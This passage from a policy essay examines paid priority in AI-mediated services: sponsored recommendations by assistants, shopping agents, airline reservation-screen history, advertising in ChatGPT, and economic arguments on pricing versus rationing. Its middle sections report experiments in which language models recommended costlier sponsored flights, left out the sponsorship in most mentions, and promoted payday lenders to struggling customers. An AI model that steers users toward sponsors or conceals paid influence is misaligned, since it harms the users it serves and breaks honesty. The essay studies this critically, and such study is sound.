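A free agent would do less to equalise bargaining. If everyone in Project Deal had received Haiku for free, those who paid for Opus would still have got better prices. A company that offers a free agent and sells a better one has a reason to keep the free one weak, just as railways had a reason to leave third-class carriages without roofs. Governments could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. Sharp and colleagues warn that a single public provider could lock people in and weaken competition, which is a reason to prefer subsidies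 that people can use with any provider.

### Matching agents of similar ability

A marketplace could instead give both sides equally capable agents, which Zhu and colleagues treat as the fair baseline for a negotiation. Nobody could then gain by paying for an upgrade, so the wasteful race in the $12 example would stop.

Giving both sides the same agent doesn't necessarily produce equal results. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, the buyer got 91.4% of the surplus, compared with 53.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 37.9% for GPT-5.2. A marketplace that assigned Qwen3-Max to everyone would therefore heavily favour buyers. To avoid this, it would need to test how each model divides the surplus, publish the results and choose a model that both sides could accept. Users' instructions would still affect the outcome.

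It would be better to give everyone a strong model than a weak one, because weak agents would waste more of the value that the two sides could share. In the same experiment, the best models achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus and the cheapest group achieved 91.0%.

Matching works only if one organisation controls both agents, as Anthropic did. A car dealer has no reason to replace its negotiating software with a weaker version because a customer asks. For ordinary goods, a simpler remedy is to charge everyone the same fixed price. The buyer's agent can still compare shops, but it can't win a discount that someone with a worse agent would miss.

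### Limits per person

When people compete for places, a limit on how many each person can book would stop a reseller from taking 200 campsites. It would also be more precise than a cap on how many agents each person can run, because an extra agent harms other campers only if it takes an extra campsite or overloads the booking system. To enforce the limit, the booking system would need to recognise when several accounts belong to one person. The identification that Pattison and colleagues want from agents would help, but checking identities also means collecting more private information.

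A limit alone wouldn't help the 900 people without agents in the campsite example, because the 100 people with agents took only one site each and got them by being faster. The campsite could instead accept requests for a whole day and then draw names at random, so that a request at 8 p.m. would have the same chance as one at 8 a.m. A fast agent would then give its owner no advantage, provided that nobody could enter twice.

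Wind suggests giving extra weight to people who have missed out before or have accessibility needs, and reserving some places for local residents. If 200 of the 1,000 campers missed out last year and their names went into the draw twice, each of them would have about a 16% chance of a site, and everyone else about 8%. Most of this year's losers would then do better next year without buying anything.

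A lottery would be a poor way to allocate medical appointments, because some patients need them more urgently than others. Giving the earliest slot to the fastest agent has the same problem. A clinic could fix this by asking about symptoms before offering a time, but it would then have to watch for agents that exaggerate symptoms to get their users seen sooner.

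## Paid placement in what an assistant recommends

An agent that books a hotel room for its user may also earn a commission from the hotel. The seller is then paying for a better position in a ranking or recommendation, known as paid placement. This can harm the user, who may get something worse or more expensive, and rival sellers, who lose a sale.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant which mattress to buy. A mattress maker could pay for a labelled advertisement below the answer, which would leave the answer unchanged. It could instead pay for the answer to recommend its mattress. If the assistant is a shopping agent, the maker could pay a commission on every mattress the agent orders.

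Someone shopping for a mattress can ignore an advertisement but can't correct for a paid recommendation, because she doesn't know what the assistant would have recommended without the payment. If an agent buys for her, she may never see the alternatives. Rival makers lose too, since an answer that recommends one mattress leaves out all the others.

### The airlines' reservation screens

Travel agents faced this problem 50 years ago. In 1976 American Airlines began putting terminals for Sabre, its reservation system, in travel agencies, and United Airlines did the same with its own system, Apollo. An agent typed a route and a date, and Sabre listed flights from many airlines, one screen at a time. A 1982 study by American found that agents chose a flight from the first screen 92% of the time, and the flight on the first line more than half the time.

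Sabre ranked flights by a formula based on factors such as journey length and how close the departure was to the requested time. American could move its own flights up by changing the factors' weights, without showing a false departure time. Thomas Petzinger's history of the industry, *Hard Landing* (1995), describes how New York Air began competing with American between New York and Detroit in 1981. New York Air's flights soon dropped to the bottom of Sabre's screen, bookings dried up, and the airline gave up the route.

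American also sold better positions to other airlines, which it called co-hosts. Only these sales were paid placement in the full sense, because American paid nothing to favour its own flights. Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress in 1983 that favouring American's flights was "the competitive raison d'être for having created the system in the first place".

In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, barred airline-owned reservation systems from ranking flights by which airline operated them. The systems had to apply the same criteria to every airline, reveal those criteria on request and stop charging some airlines more than others. But a criterion that looked neutral could still help the owner. For example, a formula that marks down journeys on which the passenger changes airlines favours a big airline that can offer both flights itself.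 Travel agents with Sabre terminals also kept booking American more often than other agents did, perhaps partly because American placed many terminals in cities where it was already strong.

The US Department of Transportation, which inherited the rules, let them lapse in 2004. By then the American airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, and travellers could compare flights online. In 2016 the department brought back a weaker rule that let websites favour an airline in their listings only if they disclosed it.

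The European Community adopted its own code of conduct in 1989, and the European Union's 2009 replacement kept the requirement for a neutral main display. The original code required nonstop flights to come first, then other direct flights, then connections, unless the traveller asked for something else. Fixing the order left less room for a clever ranking formula. It worked because a few facts are enough to sort flights, but nobody could write a similar list for every question people ask an assistant.

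### What disclosure achieved on radio and in search

In the 1950s American record companies secretly paid disc jockeys to play their songs, a practice known as payola. In 1960 Congress required stations to announce such payments but kept announced payments legal. But a song introduced as an advertisement no longer sounds like the disc jockey's own choice, so the record company loses much of what it is paying for. Some companies kept paying in secret. In 2005 Sony BMG agreed to pay $10 million after New York's attorney general found that it had rewarded stations with trips, prizes and other benefits.

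The FTC asked search engines in 2002 to mark paid results clearly, and wrote again in 2013 because the markings had become less noticeable. It cited a survey in which nearly half of searchers did not distinguish the advertisements at the top of the page from the ordinary results. Search companies design their own labels and earn more when people click advertisements, so they have little reason to make the labels stand out.

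The FTC has also acted against paid rankings that companies presented as impartial. In 2020 the operators of LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 over allegations that it sold positions in rankings it called objective.

A company can label a search advertisement because it is a separate item. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that payment could instead change how likely an assistant is to mention a product, how warmly it describes that product and how it presents competing products. Such an answer would contain no separate advertisement to label.

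### Whether models favour a sponsor when asked

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions encouraged each model to favour sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. When a customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one that cost about half as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

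Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to customers who seemed poor.

In another test, the customer had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor, but every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight. The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times, but on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of their mentions of the sponsored flight. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models least willing to recommend the expensive flight, yet when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

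These results show what models do when an operator nudges them, and they aren't evidence that any company has done so. A human travel agent with the same instructions might behave similarly. An operator may also be unable to undo the effect with a simple instruction, which is more worrying. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to serve only the customer, its rate of sponsored recommendations usually rose, often to more than 90%.

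In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% and 0% respectively. Asking for a table takes little effort, but it helps only people who think to do it.

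It also doesn't solve the worst problem that both teams found. When a customer in financial trouble asked for help and the sponsors were payday lenders, the OpenAI models in the second study promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues don't expect price comparison or better-informed users to prevent this, because the customer needs advice not to take the loan.

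The exact percentages may be unreliable because both studies used language models to grade most of the measures. In an early version of the repeat study, the grading model ran out of room to respond, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% when it should have been around 65%.

### Whether people notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a reader choosing at random would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some readers used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading models.

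| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placed first and described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with the model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with the model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

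Accuracy here means the share of the books a reader named as promoted that really were, and readers who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Persuasion had a far larger effect than a good position on a search page. The labels and the warning reduced its effect by 5.7 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. Persuasion was less effective when hidden, but still worked much better than a good search position.

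The readers may not have lost much, since the sponsored books were a random selection and no worse than the others. When the researchers offered $1 instead of the book, about a third of readers in every group kept the book. After the researchers revealed the promotion, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. The experiment can't show whether people would also accept a sponsored flight at twice the price.

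### What shopping agents do with rank and labels

When an agent shops alone, it reads the list of products itself, and a product's position strongly affects whether the agent chooses it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites an audit in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the list 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed similar patterns. The paper also cites a study in which agents so strongly preferred the first offer they received that replying fast gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering a better product.

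A marketplace that sells the top positions could sell influence over agents' purchases. Affonso simulated a market with six sellers and a platform that learned by trial and error what made money. When only the platform learned, buyers gained 27% less than in a market that ranked products by quality. They gained 37% less when the sellers also learned to bid for rank and write flattering descriptions. When the platform kept ranking by quality, the sellers' efforts did not harm buyers, because the makers of better products could afford to promote them more.

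Affonso simulated the shopping agent with a formula that gave top positions far more weight than differences in quality and price, and the exact losses depend on that assumption. The more useful result is that the platform's ranking rule determined whether sellers' tactics hurt buyers, much as Sabre's formula did for airlines.

Labels affect agents differently than they affected Salvi's readers. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which agents were less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored". The penalty shrank when the agent was told in its instructions that it worked for a booking platform. If labels deter agents, sellers have a reason to omit the labels, as the record companies did.

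Pouryousef and colleagues also looked for advertising in the outside tools that agents use to search or compare products. They checked 101,363 openly accessible servers that offer such tools and found signs of advertising on only 579 (0.57%). Of the 6,499 advertisements they found, only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure they looked for, such as the advertiser's name. About 65% of the links hid where they led.

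Most of the advertisements that the tools' operators had added were links that earn the operator a commission. The operator may have chosen the product before adding the link, so the link doesn't prove that the payment changed the recommendation, and the user can't tell whether it did. Even a good label reaches the user only if the agent's model passes it on, so Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tools mark each paid item in a standard form that the user's app can display whatever the model writes.

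### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults on the Free and Go plans may see them, while subscribers to Plus, Pro and the business and education plans don't. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day. Go subscribers may see advertisements even though they pay $8 a month in the United States.

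ChatGPT's advertisements appear below the answer with a sponsored label. In the American test, OpenAI matched them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and advertisements the user had responded to. It doesn't show them near topics such as health or politics, and it gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of clicks. *ChatGPT free for everyone but with advertising* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that when the programme reached 31 European markets in August, OpenAI at first used only the current conversation to match advertisements unless users agreed to let it use more. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the programme was bringing in revenue at a yearly rate of $1 billion at the end of August and had reached 89 countries by October.

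OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it would put users' trust ahead of revenue. The design fits that promise, because one system writes the answer and a separate one, which includes a language model that reads the conversation, picks the advertisement. An outside audit that Pouryousef and colleagues cite found that ChatGPT kept advertisements separate from its answers.

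That audit could more easily confirm where advertisements appear than whether advertisers' money affects the answers. To test for that effect, researchers could ask the same questions before and after a brand starts advertising, and check whether ChatGPT recommends it more often than similar brands that don't advertise. Comparing answers on the Free and Plus plans wouldn't be enough, because both plans could use a model trained to favour an advertiser's products. No public evidence shows that ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers.

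Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, found the first advertisements harmless enough but thought they followed the same plan as Google's 25 years earlier. He pointed out that OpenAI has reserved the right to add new formats and "buying models". OpenAI says the independence of its answers will never change, but it wrote that promise itself and could rewrite it unless something deters it.

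### A duty of loyalty for agents

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, argue that the law should stop companies from using agents against the people they serve. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent acts for its user with delegated authority, such as permission to spend her money.
2. The company behind the agent may profit from a choice that is worse for her.
3. She often can't see the options that the agent rejected, and may not approve each step.
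4. Disclosure protects only people who have the time and skill to judge it and somewhere else to go.
5. The law already requires loyalty from people in similar positions, such as lawyers.
6. Software can't owe a legal duty or pay damages, so the duty should fall on the companies that develop and deploy agents.

A proposed duty would require companies to disclose commissions and similar deals, and to stop steering users towards partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. Companies would also need consent to take certain high-stakes actions and to use an agent's data for anything beyond the task. The duty would start in fields such as health care and finance, and would need new legislation.

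The experiments support several of these steps. Wu and colleagues showed that most models will put a sponsor's interests ahead of the customer's, and Salvi and colleagues showed that labels can fail to protect people. The third step is convincing for an agent that buys things without supervision, but less so for a chatbot that lists five options with prices. The comparison with lawyers is the weakest step, because clients usually pay their lawyers, while many people pay nothing for an assistant.

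The main objection to a duty of loyalty is that free services need funding. OpenAI says advertisements help it offer better free and cheap plans, and *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that free users preferred a version with advertisements, while subscribers preferred to keep paying. If the duty removed this income, people who can't afford a subscription might get a worse assistant or none.

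The duty would still allow a labelled advertisement below an answer. It would remove the income companies earn by steering users against their interests, which is an expensive way for users to fund a service. Suppose an agent books a $1,200 flight instead of an equally good one at $600, and earns a 10% commission. The user spends an extra $600 so the company can earn $120. She would be $480 better off paying the company a $120 fee and taking the cheaper flight.

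The objection is stronger for agents that work unattended, because nobody is looking at a screen where an ad could appear, so their makers have to charge users or take money from sellers. One compromise would be to charge sellers the same fee for every purchase. The maker would still gain when the user buys something, but it would have no reason to prefer one seller or a higher price.

A duty to the user also does little to protect rival sellers. If two hotels are equally good and cost the same, an agent can send all its customers to the one that pays a commission without harming them. The other hotel still loses bookings, as New York Air did. Protecting it would take a rule more like the 1984 one, which protected competing airlines as well as travellers.

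## Arguments for and against letting payment decide

The 1984 rule on reservation screens stopped airlines from buying priority that another company wanted to sell them. Any limit on paid priority blocks sales like this, so it needs a reason. The arguments for and against letting payment decide rest on premises that hold only in some cases.

### Whether payment reveals urgency

The usual case for a price is that it sorts people by need without anyone having to examine them:

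1. People who need something urgently will pay more for it than people who don't. *Objection:* People with more money will also pay more, whether or not they are in a hurry.
2. The seller can't see how urgent each case is, and people would exaggerate if it asked. *Objection:* Sometimes a person can check, as a triage nurse does.
3. A price discourages exaggeration. *Objection:* A $30 fee discourages a cleaner far more than a banker.
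4. So selling places gets them to the people who need them most.

*The Price System and Distributive Justice*, an essay on a libertarian website, defends this method modestly, as imperfect but better in important ways than the alternatives. Critics build their own argument on the role of wealth:

1. What people will pay depends on their wealth as well as their urgency.
2. So the highest bidder may need the place less than someone who bid lower. *Objection:* Governments can reduce unequal incomes through taxes and benefits, and bids will then reflect need better.
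3. When a place protects someone's health or safety, it should go to the person who needs it most. *Objection:* The fee might do more good than the place, for example by paying for another doctor.
4. So payment shouldn't decide who gets such places.

Suppose a clinic has one appointment left today. Rosa, who earns $2,000 a month, has an infected hand. Martin, who earns $20,000, has a sore knee. Waiting until tomorrow would be four times as bad for Rosa, but a dollar matters ten times as much to her. So if Martin would pay up to $100 for the appointment, Rosa would pay at most $40, and in an auction Martin would get it for just over $40.

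| How the clinic chooses | Who gets the appointment | Expected harm, if Martin's wait counts as 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest bid | Martin | 4 |
| Coin toss | Either, with equal chances | 2.5 |
| Nurse's assessment | Rosa | 1 |

If Rosa earned more than $5,000 a month, and a dollar still mattered less to people in proportion to their income, she would outbid Martin. The auction selects the right patient only when the patients differ more in need than in income.

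### When equal shares serve need better than a price

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out a similar rule for a whole population. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective*, compared a market price with giving everyone the same share of a fixed supply. In his model each person buys

*x* = *A* − *Bλp* + *ε*

where *p* is the price and *A* and *B* are constants. The term *ε* is how far the person's need lies above or below the average. The term *λ* is how much an extra dollar matters to that person. It averages 1 and is higher for poorer people.

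Ideally, each person would get the average share plus *ε*, which is what they would buy if incomes were equal. Equal shares miss this ideal because they ignore need, and a price misses it because poorer people buy less. Weitzman measured each method's error as the average squared distance from the ideal. The price does better when

V(*ε*) > *B*²*p*²V(*λ*)

where V is the variance, a measure of spread. The left side is the spread of needs, and the right side is how far unequal incomes spread people's purchases at the price that clears the market.

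Suppose a town has enough home care for 10 hours a person. Differences in need typically change what people would buy by 3 hours, and differences in income change it by 4. If errors are measured by squaring these figures, equal shares have an error of 9 and selling the care at a market price has an error of 16, so equal shares are better. If income changed purchases by only 2 hours, selling would have an error of 4 and would be better. Other things being equal, a higher market price strengthens the case for equal shares, because income then has more effect on what people buy.

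Weitzman also stated the rule in a testable form. If need is unrelated to income, as he assumed, a price does better when more than half of the variance in purchases remains among people with the same income. A company that claims its priority tier serves urgent customers could run this test if it knew roughly what its customers earned.

In this model, need means what people would buy if incomes were equal. That definition excludes harm to people who aren't buying, such as a cyclist beside a driverless car. The model also leaves out where the money goes, which Weitzman warned "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". If the clinic sells the appointment to Martin, Rosa waits and receives none of the money. If Rosa already held the appointment and sold it to him for $70, both would be better off by their own judgment, although Rosa, the sicker patient, would still wait.

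### When inequality justifies departing from market prices

*Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) takes the payments into account. Its model has a planner who wants to maximise total welfare and knows that a dollar matters more to some people than to others, but can't see who those people are. In this model, price controls can be the best policy even though they lead to rationing, but only if there is large inequality among the buyers or among the sellers and people's behaviour in the market reveals it.

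*Inequality and Market Design* (Dworczak, 2024) gives a simplified version for buyers. Each person has a weight for how much good an extra dollar would do them, and the average weight is 1. The planner groups people by how much they would pay. If no group has an average weight above 2, selling at a single price is best. Otherwise, depending on the cost of supply, the planner may do better by offering both a high price that guarantees the good and a low price that gives only a chance of getting it. For example, a clinic might sell some same-day appointments for $100 and raffle others at $10 each.

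Even when inequality is severe, then, the best policy in the model is to offer a cheap, rationed option beside the expensive one rather than to ban paid priority. But the threshold of 2 depends on the revenue going back to everyone in equal payments, whereas a company selling priority normally keeps it. Dworczak's formula implies a lower threshold when the revenue does less good. If a dollar kept by the seller does half as much good as a dollar shared among everyone, the threshold falls to 1, which is the average weight. Almost any tendency for poorer people to bid less could then justify rationing.

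Some economists reply that income taxes should do the redistributing. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) describes the benchmark result behind this view, a 1976 theorem by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz. Under the theorem, income taxes are enough if people differ only in their ability to earn and their preferences meet a technical condition. Patients also differ in how ill they are, so the theorem doesn't settle how a clinic should allocate appointments. It also doesn't help Rosa if the government hasn't made the transfers.

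A private market can also change what a public service should do. In *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution*, Kang and Watt (2024) modelled people who choose between a private market and a government programme. They found that the private option limits how much the government can redistribute, but strengthens the case for providing some goods outside the market.

### Whether fees pay for more capacity

Everything so far has assumed a fixed number of places. Supporters of pricing argue that this misses its main benefit:

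1. Fees give the seller money and a reason to add capacity. *Objection:* Priority is worth more when the ordinary queue is slow, so the seller may prefer to add less.
2. The new capacity helps people in the ordinary queue too. *Objection:* The seller may reserve it for payers.
3. So people who don't pay end up no worse off. *Objection:* They may wait years for the benefit if the shortage is of something like trained surgeons.

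The Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian organisation, admits that prices make goods harder for poorer people to get, but argues that other methods treat goods "like manna from heaven", as if how they are shared out had no effect on how much people produce. Econlib, an economics website, applies the argument to Covid vaccines. It says that charging for doses would have got them to the public sooner and saved lives, and that many early doses went to wealthier people anyway. Whether charging would have saved lives depends on how many extra doses it would have led to, and how soon.

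The blog Interfluidity's *Price rationing* (2023) sensibly argues that pricing works well in competitive industries, where extra demand soon brings extra supply. When supply can't grow, extra demand mostly raises the price, and inequality does more damage. Far more is lost when only rich people can buy scarce food or water than when only they can buy designer handbags. AI computing can fit either case depending on the timescale, because a company can build more data centres within a year but not within a day.

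### What takes the place of money

Another argument for selling places is that a ban only changes the form of the competition:

1. When there isn't enough for everyone, some people must go without.
2. If money can't decide who they are, connections, effort or free time will. *Objection:* A lottery or an assessment of need could decide instead.
3. Those are no fairer than money. *Objection:* Everyone has 24 hours in a day, while some people have a thousand times as much money as others.
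4. So a ban replaces one unfair advantage with another.

The second premise is often true. BITRE, an Australian government research bureau, cites good schools that prefer the children of former pupils and authorities that close campsite access roads to deter less dedicated visitors. The journalist who received threats from an Instagram account got a closer review because she knew people at Meta.

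The third premise is weaker. *Queues, Rations and Market* ranks several systems by how well poor people do under each in a theoretical model. They do best with rations they can resell, then with rations they can't, then with a queue, and worst when nobody intervenes in the market. A queue therefore helps poor people less than its supporters often think. Anyone who wants to ban paid priority should say what would replace it, because equal rations are much better for poor people than a long queue.

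### Freedom to buy and consent to risk

People also defend paid priority as a matter of liberty, even if it does nothing for anyone else:

1. People may spend their own money as they like, provided they don't wrong anyone.
2. Buying an earlier place wrongs nobody. *Objection:* When capacity is fixed, the buyer's gain comes from people who didn't agree to wait longer.
3. So nobody should stop them from buying it. *Objection:* The seller may have duties even if the buyer does nothing wrong. A hospital that turns a sicker patient away can't excuse itself by pointing out that the other patient was free to offer money.

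This argument is convincing for extra legroom, and fairly convincing for a taxi. People delay each other all the time, by ordering a complicated coffee or paying with coins, and few would call that a wrong. It is much less convincing when the loss is physical danger:

1. It is wrong to put people in serious danger for one's own benefit without their consent. *Objection:* Every driver puts strangers in some danger, and nobody asks the strangers.
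2. Some forms of paid priority would do this, such as an upgrade that protects passengers by driving closer to cyclists. *Objection:* No company is known to sell one.
3. So selling them would be wrong, even if the passengers gained more than the cyclists lost. *Objection:* The passengers could compensate the cyclists.

Ordinary driving shows that imposing a small risk doesn't always require consent. But most people both create and face the risks of ordinary traffic, and the same rules of the road protect them all. A paid upgrade would shift risk from people who buy it to people who don't. Compensation works well for lost time but poorly when a cyclist is killed.

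### Goods that money should not buy

Some philosophers and economists object to selling certain goods even when the sale is efficient. Their views differ, but together they support an argument like this:

1. The purpose of a good can determine who should have it. The philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), argued that medical care should go to people who are ill and public office to people who are qualified, and that wealth shouldn't buy either. *Objection:* People disagree about what many goods are for.
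2. Some goods are so basic that people should share them fairly equally, whatever they earn. The economist James Tobin defended this view in 1970. *Objection:* Giving poor people cash would let them choose what they need most.
3. Markets are especially harmful when people are desperate or badly informed, or when the results could be disastrous for them or for society. The philosopher Debra Satz developed this test in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010). *Objection:* Regulation can often correct these faults without ending the market.
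4. So money shouldn't decide who gets some goods.

Dimand (2003), in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, explains that Tobin wanted both cash payments to the poor and an equal distribution of essentials outside the market. Weitzman's list of possible essentials includes basic food and shelter, security, legal aid and medical care, although he admitted that any line between essentials and other goods is somewhat arbitrary. The distinction can still be useful, because an ambulance is clearly an essential even though it may be hard to say whether a faster chatbot is.

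The philosopher Michael Sandel adds an objection that doesn't depend on anyone's poverty:

1. Some practices rely on shared norms, such as taking turns or treating citizens as equals.
2. Selling places changes how people see the practice. *Objection:* This is a claim about psychology, and it may be false in a particular case.
3. That change is a loss, even if everyone who took part in the sale agreed to it. *Objection:* The loss may be worth accepting if the sale saves lives.
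4. So there is a reason not to sell such places, even when nobody is worse off in any other way.

In *The moral limits of markets*, Sandel (2012) gives the example of a company that hires homeless people to wait in line for seats at hearings of the US Congress. The person in line earns money and the customer gets a seat. Sandel worries that this makes a public hearing one more thing for sale. He doesn't deny that such goods still work once someone has bought them. Sandel (2013) says of kidneys that money can buy them, and that the question is whether the law should allow it.

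The Humanist's review of Michael Sandel's *What Money Can't Buy* separates his concern about corruption from his concern about inequality. Only the concern about inequality would disappear if incomes were equal. A critical review from the Cato Institute notes that Sandel accepts that queues aren't necessarily fair. It adds that concern for fairness can even favour a sale, because poor sellers receive money from rich buyers. In an early draft of their paper, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018) answered Sandel by arguing that society should design markets with inequality in mind rather than ban them. That is a good answer to the concern about inequality, but it doesn't address corruption.

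Sandel's claim is easiest to test on services that rely on cooperation. If a social network began reading reports from paying accounts first and its users found out, those who don't pay might stop reporting dangerous posts. Researchers could count the reports before and after the change.

### Lotteries and need scores

A lottery takes no account of wealth and is cheap to run because it requires no information about anyone. Dworczak notes that national parks often use lotteries for hiking permits. But a lottery also takes no account of urgency, so it works best when a place matters about equally to everyone who wants it. Asking people how urgent their case is wouldn't fix this. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues point out in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) that everyone would then have a reason to claim the highest urgency, and the result would again be random.

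If appointments go by need score, Rosa gets hers, but staff have to spend time examining her hand. Some people exaggerate their need, and a bad measure can make the score favour the wrong people, as past spending did in the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Scoring need is easier to justify for emergency care than for a taxi, where checking each rider's reasons would be slow and intrusive.

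### Credits earned by waiting

A third alternative lets people signal urgency without money. In a "karma" system, everyone starts with the same number of credits and bids some of them for priority. The winners give up the credits they bid, and the system shares those credits among the users. This keeps the average number of credits per person constant, as *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) explains. Users can't buy or sell credits, so a person who wants priority on an urgent day has to give way on other days.

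*CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022) simulated 9,000 commuters passing through a bottleneck with a fast lane and a slow lane. A fifth of them had high incomes and valued their time six times as much as the rest did. Without any scheme, both groups queued for about 37 minutes on average. With the best possible toll on the fast lane, high-income drivers didn't queue at all and the others still queued for 37 minutes. With karma, both groups queued for about 30 minutes. Karma reduced the total queueing time by as much as the toll did, but both groups benefited.

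*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler simulation, in which pairs of people competed for one place at a time. Karma was nearly as efficient as an all-knowing allocator that always served the more urgent person, and it shared places more evenly. This required users who cared about the future. When everyone thought only of today, they bid all their credits at once. If winners also paid the losers directly, instead of everyone sharing the payments, karma did no better than a coin toss.

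Hoarding is another problem. Patient users slowly built up more credits than impatient ones, but a small tax on large balances corrected this. In the commuter simulation, people who travelled before the rush hour didn't need to bid and tended to collect all the credits, so the designers suggested a cap.

Karma's most serious weakness is that it gives no extra help to people who have urgent needs more often. In one simulation, most users had urgent needs 10% of the time, while a tenth had them half the time. That tenth won 68% of their contests under the all-knowing allocator but only 44% under karma, a smaller share than other users won. A chronically ill patient could therefore run out of credits because of her illness. A designer could give such people more credits, but would first have to identify them, as a need score does.

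Real people also bid less well than simulated ones. In the 2024 experiment, 400 online workers played 50 rounds in groups of 20, earning more if they won when their assigned urgency was high. The researchers divided participants into tenths by results, and every tenth except the lowest did better than the matching tenth would have under random allocation. The lowest tenth was mostly people who had stopped playing.

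The gains still fell well short of what the theory predicted, partly because people bid too much in rounds that weren't urgent. In one version of the game, the online workers typically gained about 13% over random allocation, while graduate students in a game theory class gained 37%. Elokda and colleagues suggest letting people decide whether to bid and having a bot choose the amount. That would help inexperienced users, but if some people could buy better bots than others, money would again influence who gets priority.

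American food banks already use a similar system. They bid "shares" for donated food, and at the end of each day the system redistributes the shares they spent. It has increased participation and the flow of donations. Food banks need food every day, so they can make up for losing today by winning next week, which isn't possible for a person who has one emergency in ten years.

Shared computing is a more natural use for karma credits, because the same customers return constantly. One version guarantees each user part of their normal share whenever they need it and allocates the rest by credits, which would protect baseline service. *Credit Fairness* (2026) notes that this version still lacks a formal theoretical analysis.

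### The facts that decide a case

Which arguments apply depends mostly on whether the people who lose out agreed to paid priority, how badly they could be hurt, whether the fees fund enough extra capacity to make up for their loss, and whether someone can check who needs help most.

| Case | Did the others agree? | What could they lose? | Could fees add capacity? | Can someone check need? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
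| Members go first for a taxi | Usually not | Minutes | Yes, if they pay for more cars | Not easily |
| Discount for slower AI answers | Yes, those who wait chose it | Minutes | It uses spare capacity | Not needed |
| Large advertisers' reports go to moderators first | No | Possibly their safety | Yes, if they pay for more moderators | Often, from the report |
| Passengers buy a safer lane position | No | Possibly their lives | No, it only moves the risk | Not relevant |

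Charging for priority is defensible when those who wait lose little and need is hard to check, as with the taxi. It is easier to defend if riders' incomes are similar or the fees put more cars on the road. The discount for slower answers is even easier to defend, because the people who wait pay less.

Urgency should set the order in which moderators review reports, because the possible harm is serious and the reports often show who is in danger. Fees could still pay for more moderators without buying anyone an earlier review. The case against selling priority is clearest for lane position, because cyclists have not agreed to the risk and more revenue would not add space on the road.

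## Laws that restrict paid priority

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general law against paid priority. They regulate it one service at a time, often through laws that legislators wrote with other problems in mind. These laws use five main tools:

| Tool | Example | What it stops | How a firm could get round it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban the sale of priority | Net neutrality rules | Websites paying an internet provider to carry their data first | Sell priority to subscribers instead, or call the fast lane a separate service |
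| Forbid looking at payment | EMTALA, the US emergency-care law | Checking a patient's insurance before examining her | Use something that goes with wealth, such as past spending |
| Require disclosure | New York's notice on personalised prices | Secretly using personal data to set a price | Post the notice so widely that people ignore it |
| Guarantee a minimum service | California's law on firefighters' data | Slowing a fire crew's connection in an emergency | Do nothing until the customer asks |
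| Limit what one buyer may take | The US law on ticket bots | Using software to evade a limit on tickets per person | Spread purchases over many accounts |

A rule against considering payment is narrower than a ban on sales. EMTALA, for example, still lets a hospital charge extra for a private room.

### Net neutrality as a ban on selling priority

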